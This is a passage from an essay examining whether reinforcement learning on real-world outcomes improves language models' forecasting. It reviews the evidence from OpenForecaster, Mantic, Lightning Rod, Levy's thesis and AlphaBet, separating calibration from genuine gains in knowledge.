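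Consistency checks are useful because they don't require waiting for the events to happen. Chandak and colleagues applied them to yes-or-no questions about events as late as 2028, without retrieved articles. They used an arbitrage measure and a "frequentist" measure, which compares contradictions with the random variation expected from a consistent forecaster.

The main text of their paper says that training reduced contradictions by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one. But the appendix of the current version gives much smaller overall reductions of 15% and 4%. Their blog post, *OpenForecaster*, gives the same smaller figures and breaks them down by type of check:

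| Check | What a consistent forecaster must do | Change in arbitrage | Change in frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | Never rate "A and B" as more likely than A | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, rate B at least as likely as A | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | Give reworded questions the same probability | −33% | −17% |
| But | Make A plus "B but not A" equal "A or B" | −31% | −14% |
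| And/or | Make A plus B equal "A and B" plus "A or B" | −25% | −9% |
| Expected evidence | Make A equal its average probability with and without B | −18% | −19% |
| Negation | Make A plus "not A" equal 100% | +46% | +37% |
| Overall | | −15% | −4% |

OpenForecaster improved on six of the checks but got considerably worse on negation, the check in the interest rate example. It would be odd for a model to develop a more coherent picture of the world while getting worse at recognising that an event either happens or doesn't.

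Lower probabilities could explain this pattern. A forecaster who answered 0% to every question would pass all the checks except negation. "A and B" would never be more likely than A, reworded questions would always get the same answer, and checks that compare sums of probabilities would have zero on both sides. It would fail negation because A and "not A" would add up to 0% instead of 100%. OpenForecaster doesn't go nearly that far, but open-ended training may have taught it to give lower probabilities in general. That would shrink many contradictions without improving the model's understanding of how events are related.

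Alternatively, the model may really have learned to handle "and" and "or" while developing a separate problem with negation. Comparing its average probability before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. Without that comparison, the 15% reduction is weak evidence of a more coherent world model.

### Does scoring one question at a time reward coherence?

Training on outcomes gives a model some incentive to make consistent forecasts. The true probabilities of events never contradict each other, and a model that reported them all would get the best expected score. But a model with imperfect forecasts may improve its score very little by removing its contradictions.

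In the interest rate example, subtracting five points from each forecast gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. This improves the average Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025, whether or not the bank cuts rates. An obvious contradiction therefore worsens the forecaster's score very little.

Two forecasters can get the same expected score when only one of them is consistent. Suppose the true chance of a rate cut is 60%. One forecaster says 70% for a cut and 30% for no cut, while another says 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%. All four forecasts are off by ten points, so the two forecasters have identical expected Brier scores. If training scores the questions separately, it rewards both forecasters equally on average.

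FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes a forecasting system that the company sells. The system looks for common causes behind thousands of questions, then adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent with each other. For example, a blockade of a shipping lane might raise the price of oil, reduce airline profits and make an interest rate cut less likely. An agent that studied each question separately might assume that the blockade was likely in one forecast and unlikely in another.

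The idea is much older than language models. In 1966, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation drew up grids showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. Experts had to fill in the grids by hand and couldn't keep up as the world changed. FutureSearch lets language models find the connections and revise them.

FutureSearch tested this step on questions that had already resolved, using forecasts from nine different agents. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were individually significant. Most questions had no related questions in the benchmark, so the system left their forecasts unchanged. Where it changed a forecast, the average gain was about 0.0048. Removing contradictions like the one about interest rates would produce that gain if it moved each forecast by about seven points.

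These gains are small, although FutureSearch notes that 0.003 is roughly the gap between second and fourth place on its own leaderboard. When Metaculus tested a correction for overconfidence on its bots, it improved their scores by 0.016, about five times the largest of these gains, though on different questions. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result and ran the test on its own benchmark. It was leading Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament when it published these figures, but its lead reflects its whole system, including its searches and choice of models.

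The agents were recent general models that spent several minutes researching each question, and making their forecasts consistent still helped somewhat. The agents whose forecasts were already the most consistent gained almost nothing. FutureSearch also found that how much adjustment an agent needed predicted its accuracy, so more consistent agents do seem to forecast better.

The network of causes that FutureSearch calls a world model is a record kept outside the language model, not a representation in its weights. It could make a company's forecasts more coherent without changing the language model. To change the model, developers would have to train it on groups of related questions and penalise contradictions between its answers.

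Consistency training could cover questions that can't yet be checked against outcomes, such as those about the next decade or a policy no government has tried, because trainers could penalise contradictory answers immediately. They would need to include many negation checks, or the model could get most of the reward by giving low probabilities to everything. They would also still need real outcomes, because a false theory of the economy can be consistent.

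## Mantic's model: what ten thousand yes-or-no outcomes can teach

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots, tried training like OpenForecaster's on a much larger model and gave it better research (Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic, 2026, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*). The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, initially forecast worse than every frontier model in the comparison. After training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, it forecast slightly better than all of them. The post appeared on the website of Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Mantic used, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

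Every question was about whether an event would happen before a given date. Before training began, Mantic's research agents gathered information on each question and summarised it in a prompt. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, the agents would look for signs of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news of Venezuela's economy. The model did not search for information itself, so training could only change how it used the summary and its existing knowledge.

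The model doesn't state a probability directly. It describes several scenarios, gives each a weight and a spread of possible dates, and a tool combines them:

Probability of the event by date *t* = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + …

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first scenario and *F*₁(*t*) is the chance that the event has happened by date *t* if that scenario is true. For example, the model might give 30% to a scenario in which the president has decided to attack, with an average wait of one month, and 70% to one in which he hasn't, with an average wait of 20 months. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of an attack within two months is 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.33.

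The model made eight attempts at each question, and the Brier score set the reward for each.

### Reading the baseline score

Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. It used the baseline score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines by comparing a forecast with a 50% guess:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Someone who says 80% gets 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

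Most of the events in these tournaments don't happen, so a forecaster can do well above zero without reading the questions. In the previous quarter, 18.8% of the equivalent questions had resolved "yes". Someone who answered 18.8% to everything would score:

100 × (1 + log₂ 0.188) = −141 when the event happens

100 × (1 + log₂ 0.812) = 70 when it does not

Mantic gives the average as 22.3, which implies that about 22.6% of the test events happened, since 0.226 × (−141) + 0.774 × 70 ≈ 22.3. A forecaster who knew the exact rate and predicted 22.6% for every event would have scored only about 0.6 points more.

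The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the forecaster typically gave to the actual outcome (the geometric mean).

| Forecaster | Baseline score | Typical probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0 | 50% |
| 18.8% on every question | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

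Mantic also trained the model without the research summaries and the scenario tool. That version gained 3 points instead of 7 and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them, so the research and tools helped more than the training did. Training the main version for longer did not improve it further.

### How much of the gain was calibration?

The untrained model already beat the constant forecast by 16 points, so it was using more information than the base rate. It could still have gained 7 points from better calibration alone. For example, a forecaster might sort the questions into two groups. Three-quarters are unlikely events, 10% of which happen, and the rest are likelier events, 60% of which happen. If the forecaster overconfidently predicts 4% for the first group and 80% for the second, the baseline score is 33.1. Predicting 10% and 60% for the same groups raises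 it by over 7 points, to 40.6.

That change lowers the Brier score by about 0.013. Metaculus's correction for overconfidence lowered its bots' Brier scores by 0.016, and *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that those forecasts came from the first two quarters of 2025, a period that includes Mantic's test tournament. A two-constant correction might therefore have produced most of gpt-oss-120b's gain, though it might have produced much less, because the bots were a mixture of systems and gpt-oss-120b may have been better calibrated.

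Researchers could settle this with the model's individual forecasts from before and after training, by recalibrating the untrained model and comparing how the two versions rank the events. If the model's average forecast moved towards 22.6%, that would also suggest it had learned a better base rate. Mantic's post reports average scores but not calibration error or any measure of ranking.

Training helped the model less when it had no research, which is some evidence that more than calibration improved. A model with no news has more reason to be unsure, so if training had only taught caution, we might expect it to help at least as much without research. The larger gain with research suggests that the model also learned to use the research better. But Mantic removed the research and the scenario tool together, so some of the difference may come from learning to use the tool.

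Another doubt is that Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, about six months past the end of the test tournament, so the research summaries for later questions could mention how events in the tournament turned out. The effect is probably small because all eight attempts at a question read the same summary. The algorithm strengthens some attempts and weakens others, so a fact that all of them repeat gets little net reinforcement. Splitting the questions by date would remove the doubt, and Thinking Machines now offers a public recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, that does this.

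Mantic's result is also a backtest, and smaller experiments in live tournaments have been less encouraging. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a bot, built on a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini, that competed in a short Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. On yes-or-no questions it averaged −0.7, against 2.4 for a simpler baseline. It beat the baseline on numerical questions, 14.6 to 9.3, but the sample was small.

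### Errors that other models don't make

Averaging several forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. If two forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + *r*)/2. With a correlation of 0.9 the variance falls by only 5%, but with 0.5 it falls by 25%.

Mantic found that combining Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts with those of most other frontier models adds little because the forecasts are similar. Its trained model was as accurate, but its forecasts differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Mantic then removed each model in turn and found the best replacement. Accuracy fell most without Grok 4 and second most without the trained model.

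Forecasting training may have taught the model something about the world that the others missed, but its errors could also differ from theirs for other reasons. Grok 4 was even harder to replace, and it has no known training specifically for forecasting. The trained model also started from different pretraining, and the Brier reward may have given it different habits, such as staying closer to the base rate. A useful control would put the untrained gpt-oss-120b in the combination after correcting its calibration. If it contributed nearly as much, the different errors would have come from pretraining.

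### The Lightning Rod studies

Lightning Rod Labs, a start-up that generates forecasting questions from news, has published calibration figures for similar training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model saw each question once, in date order, along with news headlines from before the forecast. All 1,265 test questions came after the last training outcome.

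Their experiments show how easily the training can produce overconfidence. A standard algorithm called GRPO compares several attempts at a question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If an event has a 10% chance and two attempts predict 0% and 10%, the 0% forecast scores 0.01 higher when the event doesn't happen, and the 10% forecast scores 0.19 higher when it does. The correct forecast therefore scores higher on average, by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences equal in size, and because the 0% forecast scores higher nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards it.

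With this division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. For example, the model gave a probability of zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Mantic also left the division out.

The best method lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 machine-written questions and combining seven forecasts lowered it to 0.190, which was better than OpenAI's o1 at 0.202 but well behind the market price at 0.151. Together, these two changes improved the score less than training on the original 10,000 questions had.

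*Future-as-Label*, a later study by Turtel and colleagues, used 5,120 questions and improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27%. Before training, the model scored 0.247 on 293 Metaculus questions, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved this only to 0.239, so most of the error didn't come from random variation between attempts.

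The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much calibration contributed. The study reports the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, whereas the Murphy decomposition uses the average squared gap. If the gap is about the same at every level of confidence, squaring it gives the calibration part of the Brier score, and subtracting that part leaves a score for sorting alone:

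| Model | Brier score | Average calibration gap | Brier score minus squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.175 |

On this estimate, calibration accounts for just over half of the trained model's gain. The true share is probably higher, because a gap that varies has a larger average square than a uniform gap of the same average size. Adjusting for calibration shrinks the smaller model's lead over Qwen3-235B even more, from 0.032 to about 0.006, so it may have beaten a model seven times its size mainly by being better calibrated.

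By the same estimate, calibration explains only about a fifth of the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement from the first 10,000 questions. Its average gap was already small before training, at 0.089, and fell to 0.067 afterwards. Most of the gain seems to come from better distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. Some of it could reflect more reliable formatting, since the study scored a missing answer as a 50% forecast.

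A betting simulation also suggests that the model had useful information. Where Polymarket's price was between 40% and 60%, the final model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Making a forecast less extreme doesn't change which side of 50% it falls on, so calibration probably doesn't explain these wins. But the model could have got the information from the headlines or from pretraining, and the untrained model's simulated bets made money too.

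### About a kilobyte of outcomes

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 outcomes carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The model learns less than that because it can already partly predict the outcomes. The untrained model's baseline score of 38.6 means that the average outcome gave it 1 − 0.386 = 0.614 bits of surprise. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, all 10,000 outcomes gave it about 770 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of text.

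Pretraining supplies far more information. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) puts a typical language model's loss at around one bit per token. At that rate, ten trillion pretraining tokens would carry over a terabyte of information, about a billion times as much as the 10,000 outcomes. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a similar argument against reinforcement learning in general.

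Schulman argues that the usual algorithms learn roughly one bit per attempt, because the reward enters the update as a single number at the end. In one of his experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. Training only a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the full model, as we would expect if there was little to store.

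Forecasting provides even less information per attempt than mathematics, where each attempt can test a different answer. Mantic scores all eight forecasts of an event against the same outcome, so the 80,000 rewards contain only 10,000 outcomes' worth of information.

Ten thousand yes-or-no outcomes carry at most 10,000 bits of information. That is more than enough to learn the two constants in a calibration correction, which need about 20 bits if each has three digits. But a list of which of 100 economic variables directly affect which others would need up to 9,900 bits, one for each of the 100 × 99 possible effects. That would leave almost nothing for learning how strong the effects are, so the outcomes couldn't teach a detailed causal model of the economy from scratch.

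Schulman's limit applies to algorithms that learn only from the final reward. He points out that a method could learn more from each attempt if it also trained the model to predict its observations. For example, a forecaster could learn to predict the text of next month's news articles as well as whether an event happens, but that would be very close to more pretraining.

### When coin flips replace the answers

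Much of the information in an outcome is also luck. If a model correctly says 40% and the event happens, the reward is poor, and a worse forecast of 70% would have done better. Amit Levy tested how much this matters in his Oxford thesis. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, took school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75, and trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways:

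- In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer.
- In the randomised version, the answer became the chance of a weighted coin flip. If the right answer was 40, the trainer marked the model against 100 with 40% probability and against 0 otherwise.
- In the format-only version, the model got a reward for laying out its answer correctly, whatever the answer was.

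After 512 examples, the regular version got about 75% of the problems right and the format-only version about 67.5%. The randomised version averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Training on coin flips was therefore no better than training with no information about the answers. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful.

The small number of examples explains part of this. It takes several hundred outcomes to distinguish a correct forecast from one that is ten percentage points off, and Levy's model had only 512 for everything it needed to learn. His algorithm also divided rewards by their spread, which pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% when outcomes are random. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that this weakens his results from training on outcomes. The test shows that luck can overwhelm the signal in a small training set, but it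 doesn't rule out learning from 10,000 outcomes with a better algorithm.

Levy trained models on market prices instead of yes-or-no outcomes. A price in whole percentage points can carry more than six bits of information, and it doesn't depend on how one event turned out. After training on 512 Polymarket questions with short news summaries, small Qwen models matched the market's prices more closely than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at about the same level, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models. This fits the pretraining claim, since the model with more general ability made better use of the extra evidence.

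He has since become more optimistic about outcomes. In *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, he argues that outcomes, like typos in pretraining text, sometimes penalise a good prediction but average out over many examples. He also found that training on market prices carried over poorly to other questions. He suspects the model learned to look for somebody else's forecast, which is easy to find for a popular market but not for an obscure question. His explanation for the earlier plateau may apply to Mantic's model too, because that model also worked from summaries written in advance.

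### Adding abilities or selecting them

Reinforcement learning has improved language models far more than these small amounts of information might suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that some models improve noticeably after ten training steps, and attributes this to how relevant the information is. Pretraining learns from every token, most of which have little to do with any particular task, while each reward directly concerns success at the task. A few bits are enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 ways of reasoning about a question takes only about ten bits, even if each way depends on a great deal of knowledge.

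This reply explains how Mantic's model could improve so much, but it mostly supports the pretraining claim. The same essay argues that reinforcement learning can't teach something that requires a lot of new information, such as a language, and that improvements on one task usually have little effect on others. If so, practice on elections and wars may bring out knowledge the model already had about them, without making it better at planning a company's research.

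Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can also create abilities, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 2% chance on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes common, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

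Yue and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models' lines of reasoning already appeared among the untrained models' samples, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the narrowing to problems the untrained model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one has succeeded.

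Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the few token choices that account for the gain from training. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, training raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 10% to 19.3%. They then let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

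It's hard to see how "Alright" could contain any mathematics, so that part of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. The source of the gain from the later substitutions is less clear. They came from the trained model, and using the untrained model's own first choice at the same points recovered much less of the gain. Training may have taught the model what to write at a few critical points.

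Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that it solved some of them later in training, while it stopped solving some problems that it had solved before. Chance explains some of these new successes. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. More convincingly, when the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on difficult tests.

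Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation that could reconcile the two sides. They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. A five-step chain succeeds about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) if each step has a 30% chance of being right, and about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if each has a 70% chance. Training that only improves skills a model already has can therefore let the model solve problems that were practically out of reach before.

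This is probably the most promising version of the forecasting claim for a training set of Mantic's size. A model may already have learned how a port strike affects shipping, how shipping affects prices and how a central bank responds to inflation, but make too many mistakes to connect them. If training made each step more reliable, the model could reach conclusions it had almost never reached before, without learning any new economics. But a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about the steps, because faulty reasoning can easily lead to a good forecast.

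Pass@*k* can't settle the matter for yes-or-no forecasts either, because two attempts of 0% and 100% will always include the right answer. It would work better on open-ended questions, such as who will be a country's next prime minister. Researchers could select the questions that only the trained model gets right on its first attempt, ask the untrained model each one 256 times, and check how often the correct name appears among its answers. Correct names that never appeared would be worth examining for new knowledge, after ruling out any that the trained model could have picked up from recent news in its training questions.

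## AlphaBet: separating better searching from better judgement

OpenForecaster and Mantic's model both learned to forecast from articles that someone else chose. A human forecaster also has to decide what to look up, and someone who understands an event well should have a better idea of what to look for. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do its own research as well as forecast. They then measured how much of its improvement came from finding better articles and how much from making better use of them.

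They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their training set had only 1,028 events, all from Polymarket, and most had more than two possible answers. The model forecast each event on three to ten different dates before it resolved. On each date it could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations in Python, but the search returned nothing dated after the day of the forecast. *Forecast-Dojo*, an earlier project by an overlapping team (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supplied the events and the design for the archive, which holds 18.8 million articles.

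The reward was a Brier score for questions with several possible answers, which sums the squared differences between probability and outcome over all the answers. It ranges from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is twice the ordinary Brier score. Giving every answer the same probability would score an average of 0.771 on the test questions.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

An agent can forecast badly because it missed an important article or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the articles it found. Ye and colleagues define three forecasts for each question and date:

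- *q* is the best possible forecast from everything in the archive up to that date.
- *h* is the best possible forecast from what the agent found.
- *p* is the forecast the agent gave.

They prove that, on average, the agent's score falls short of the best possible score by:

Information gap + reporting gap = D(*q*, *h*) + D(*h*, *p*)

For the Brier score, D is the sum of the squared differences between two forecasts.

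Suppose an agent has found articles that justify a 60% chance of an interest rate cut, but it forecasts 90%. It missed a speech by the bank's governor. In half of such cases the speech would have raised the chance to 80%, and in the other half it would have lowered it to 40%. The information gap is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, because the speech would have moved the chances of both "cut" and "no cut" by 20 points. The reporting gap is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the total is 0.26. If the agent had found the speech but still forecast 90%, its average score would be the same, and the whole 0.26 would be a reporting gap.

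The separation between better searching and better judgement holds only on average. When the speech pointed to a cut, the agent's forecast of 90% was closer to the best forecast than a more cautious forecast of 60% would have been.

Neither gap measures the quality of a world model by itself. The forecast *h* is what an ideal reader who knows how central banks behave would conclude, so the reporting gap includes errors from mistaken economics as well as from overconfidence and careless reading. A better world model could also shrink the information gap, by helping the agent recognise that the governor's speech was worth looking for.

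### The results

Ye and colleagues tested the model on 230 later Forecast-Dojo events, which ran between March and May 2026, and on 343 FutureX questions. They also tested BLF, a program that makes the untrained model keep a written record of its beliefs while it researches. BLF has an advantage in the table because its score comes from the average of four forecasts, while the others were scored one forecast at a time.

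| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| The same model with BLF | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
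| AlphaBet, trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training improved accuracy by about nine percentage points, which better calibration alone couldn't do, and brought the model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ye and colleagues report in the Forecast-Dojo paper that Polymarket's prices did much better, with a Brier score of 0.498 and an accuracy of 64.5%. Traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive.

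Without changing any weights, BLF achieved more than half of AlphaBet's Brier gain on Forecast-Dojo, but only about a quarter of its gain on FutureX. Some of the gain from training can therefore come from better procedure and averaging.

Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks from closing, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. Both versions trained on the same 1,028 outcomes, so the improvement can't come from learning from more outcomes. Those outcomes carry at most about 2,300 bits of information, less than a quarter of the limit for Mantic's 10,000. The extra dates gave the model practice at judging how much the same event could still change. The version trained on one date also repeated each task more often, so overfitting may explain some of the difference.

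### Exchanging the documents

To separate searching from judgement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had found for each test question. They then tested several models that couldn't search on each question with the untrained model's articles, with AlphaBet's articles, and with no articles. All the scores are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
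|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every model's forecast scores by 0.011 to 0.016. They helped even models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so AlphaBet had found more useful evidence, not just articles that suited its own way of reading. When both models read the same articles, AlphaBet's score was better by 0.058 to 0.060, about four times the improvement from changing the articles.

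AlphaBet also did better without any articles, by 0.035. That leaves about 0.024 of its lead that appeared only when there was something to read. The whole improvement from the untrained model with its own articles to AlphaBet with its own articles was 0.074, which divides roughly as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Brier gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better articles | 0.015 | 20% |
| Better use of articles | 0.024 | 32% |
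| Better forecasts even without articles | 0.035 | 47% |

The division is approximate, because a habit that helps a model with no evidence may help it less when it has some.

The gain in the main test was larger, at 0.105, mostly because the untrained model scored 0.731 when it did its own research and 0.702 when it only read the articles it had found. Scoring rules may explain much of this difference. An unusable answer received the worst possible score of 2 in the main test, but counted as equal probabilities in the exchange. The difference could arise if roughly 2% of the untrained model's answers were unusable. In that case, part of the headline improvement could come from more reliable formatting.

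### What improved without documents?

The 0.035 improvement without articles is the most interesting result for the forecasting claim, because neither searching nor reading can explain it, so it must come from AlphaBet's weights. But both models were very poor forecasters without articles. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. Doing that would have produced 0.030 of the 0.035 improvement, and AlphaBet's 0.765 was only slightly better.

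Overconfidence can easily make a model with some knowledge score worse than one with none. In the Forecast-Dojo tests, Ye and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.805 without tools on the same events, yet its favourite answer was right 34% of the time, compared with 23% for random guessing. Suppose five candidates are running for a post and a model's favourite wins 34% of the time. If the others are equally likely, the average scores would be:

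| Probability for the favourite | Probability for each of the others | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 34% | 16.5% | 0.78 |

Moving from 60% to 34% improves the score by more than twice AlphaBet's 0.035 gain without changing the favourite. Calibration could therefore account for AlphaBet's entire gain.

Another possibility is that the model learned base rates. After practice on a thousand prediction-market questions, it might have learned that events usually don't happen by the deadline in the question, or that the front-runner in a crowded race wins less often than commentators suggest. This is knowledge about the world, and it can change which answer the model ranks first, but it is much shallower than a model of how governments or companies behave.

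AlphaBet may also have learned recent news during training. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, while the training questions ran until February 2026, just before the test period. Ye and colleagues trained the model on its own reasoning, which presumably repeated facts from the articles it read. They did not train it to predict the articles' text, which would have made memorising them easy. Recent facts help on these questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose knowledge runs to mid-February 2026, scored 0.725 without articles.

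The final possibility, which supporters of the forecasting claim hope for, is that AlphaBet learned more about causes and effects. A score of 0.765 shows little sign of this, but general knowledge of politics may not help much with a question about a particular vote when the model hasn't read the news.

The most useful next measurement would be to compare the two models' forecasts without articles after correcting their calibration, using the 80 events that Ye and colleagues set aside for choosing settings. It would be enough to raise every probability to the same power and rescale them to add up to 100%, which makes forecasts more or less confident without changing the order of the outcomes. If the untrained model then matched AlphaBet, the 0.035 difference between them would be due to calibration.

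If AlphaBet still led, researchers could replace the people and countries in the questions with invented ones. This should remove a lead based on recent facts, but not one based on base rates or causal knowledge. They could then write pairs of questions that differ in one relevant condition, such as whether an invented country's central bank is independent. The base rate for "Will inflation exceed 5%?" would be the same in both, so only a model that knew why independence matters should change its forecast in the right direction.

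### Why dividing the rewards harms calibration

The first Lightning Rod study had already found that GRPO can make a forecaster overconfident, because the algorithm divides the differences in reward between attempts by their standard deviation. This keeps easy and hard problems on a similar scale in mathematics, but in forecasting it discards the information contained in the size of those differences.

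For example, two attempts might forecast 9% and 11% for an event with a true probability of 10%. On the ordinary Brier score, the 9% forecast does better by 0.004 if the event doesn't happen, and the 11% forecast does better by 0.036 if it does. The second difference is nine times as large, which exactly offsets the event being nine times less likely to happen than not. Division makes the two differences the same size, so training pushes the forecasts down because the event usually doesn't happen.

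Ye and colleagues work out where this push leads when there are many possible answers. In a large group of attempts, training acts as if the true probability of answer *k* were proportional to:

*h*ₖ/(*s*ₖ + *ε*)

Here *h*ₖ is the probability that the evidence supports, *s*ₖ is the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards if *k* is right, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result equals the supported probability only if *s*ₖ is the same for every answer. In the example, *s*ₖ is nine times larger for "yes" than for "no", so the odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, and training pushes the forecast toward about 1.2% instead of 10%. As the forecasts fall, the imbalance grows, which lowers the target further.

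For an event with a true probability of 60%, the same calculation gives a target of about 69%. When there are two possible answers, the division exaggerates the probability of the more likely one but doesn't change which one that is, so it can ruin calibration while hardly affecting accuracy. With more than two answers, it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between answers, though in Ye and colleagues' experiments it made the model overconfident.

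They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the division. When the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the Brier score after 39 training steps was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. When the reward was the Brier score, the scores were 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it, but about half of that gap came from unusable answers. Neither pair differed significantly in accuracy on the questions that both models answered properly, and in the Murphy decomposition the damage was mainly to calibration.

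The effect is large enough to make comparisons between studies misleading. Changing one line of the training algorithm shifted the Brier score by 0.09, almost as much as AlphaBet's whole improvement, with little change in which answers the models gave the highest probability. Two trained forecasters with very different scores may therefore contain much the same knowledge.

### OpenForecaster's method in an agent that searches

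Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, using 52,183 new questions written from news articles. The model again trained on supplied passages, but they tested it with the same search tools as AlphaBet.

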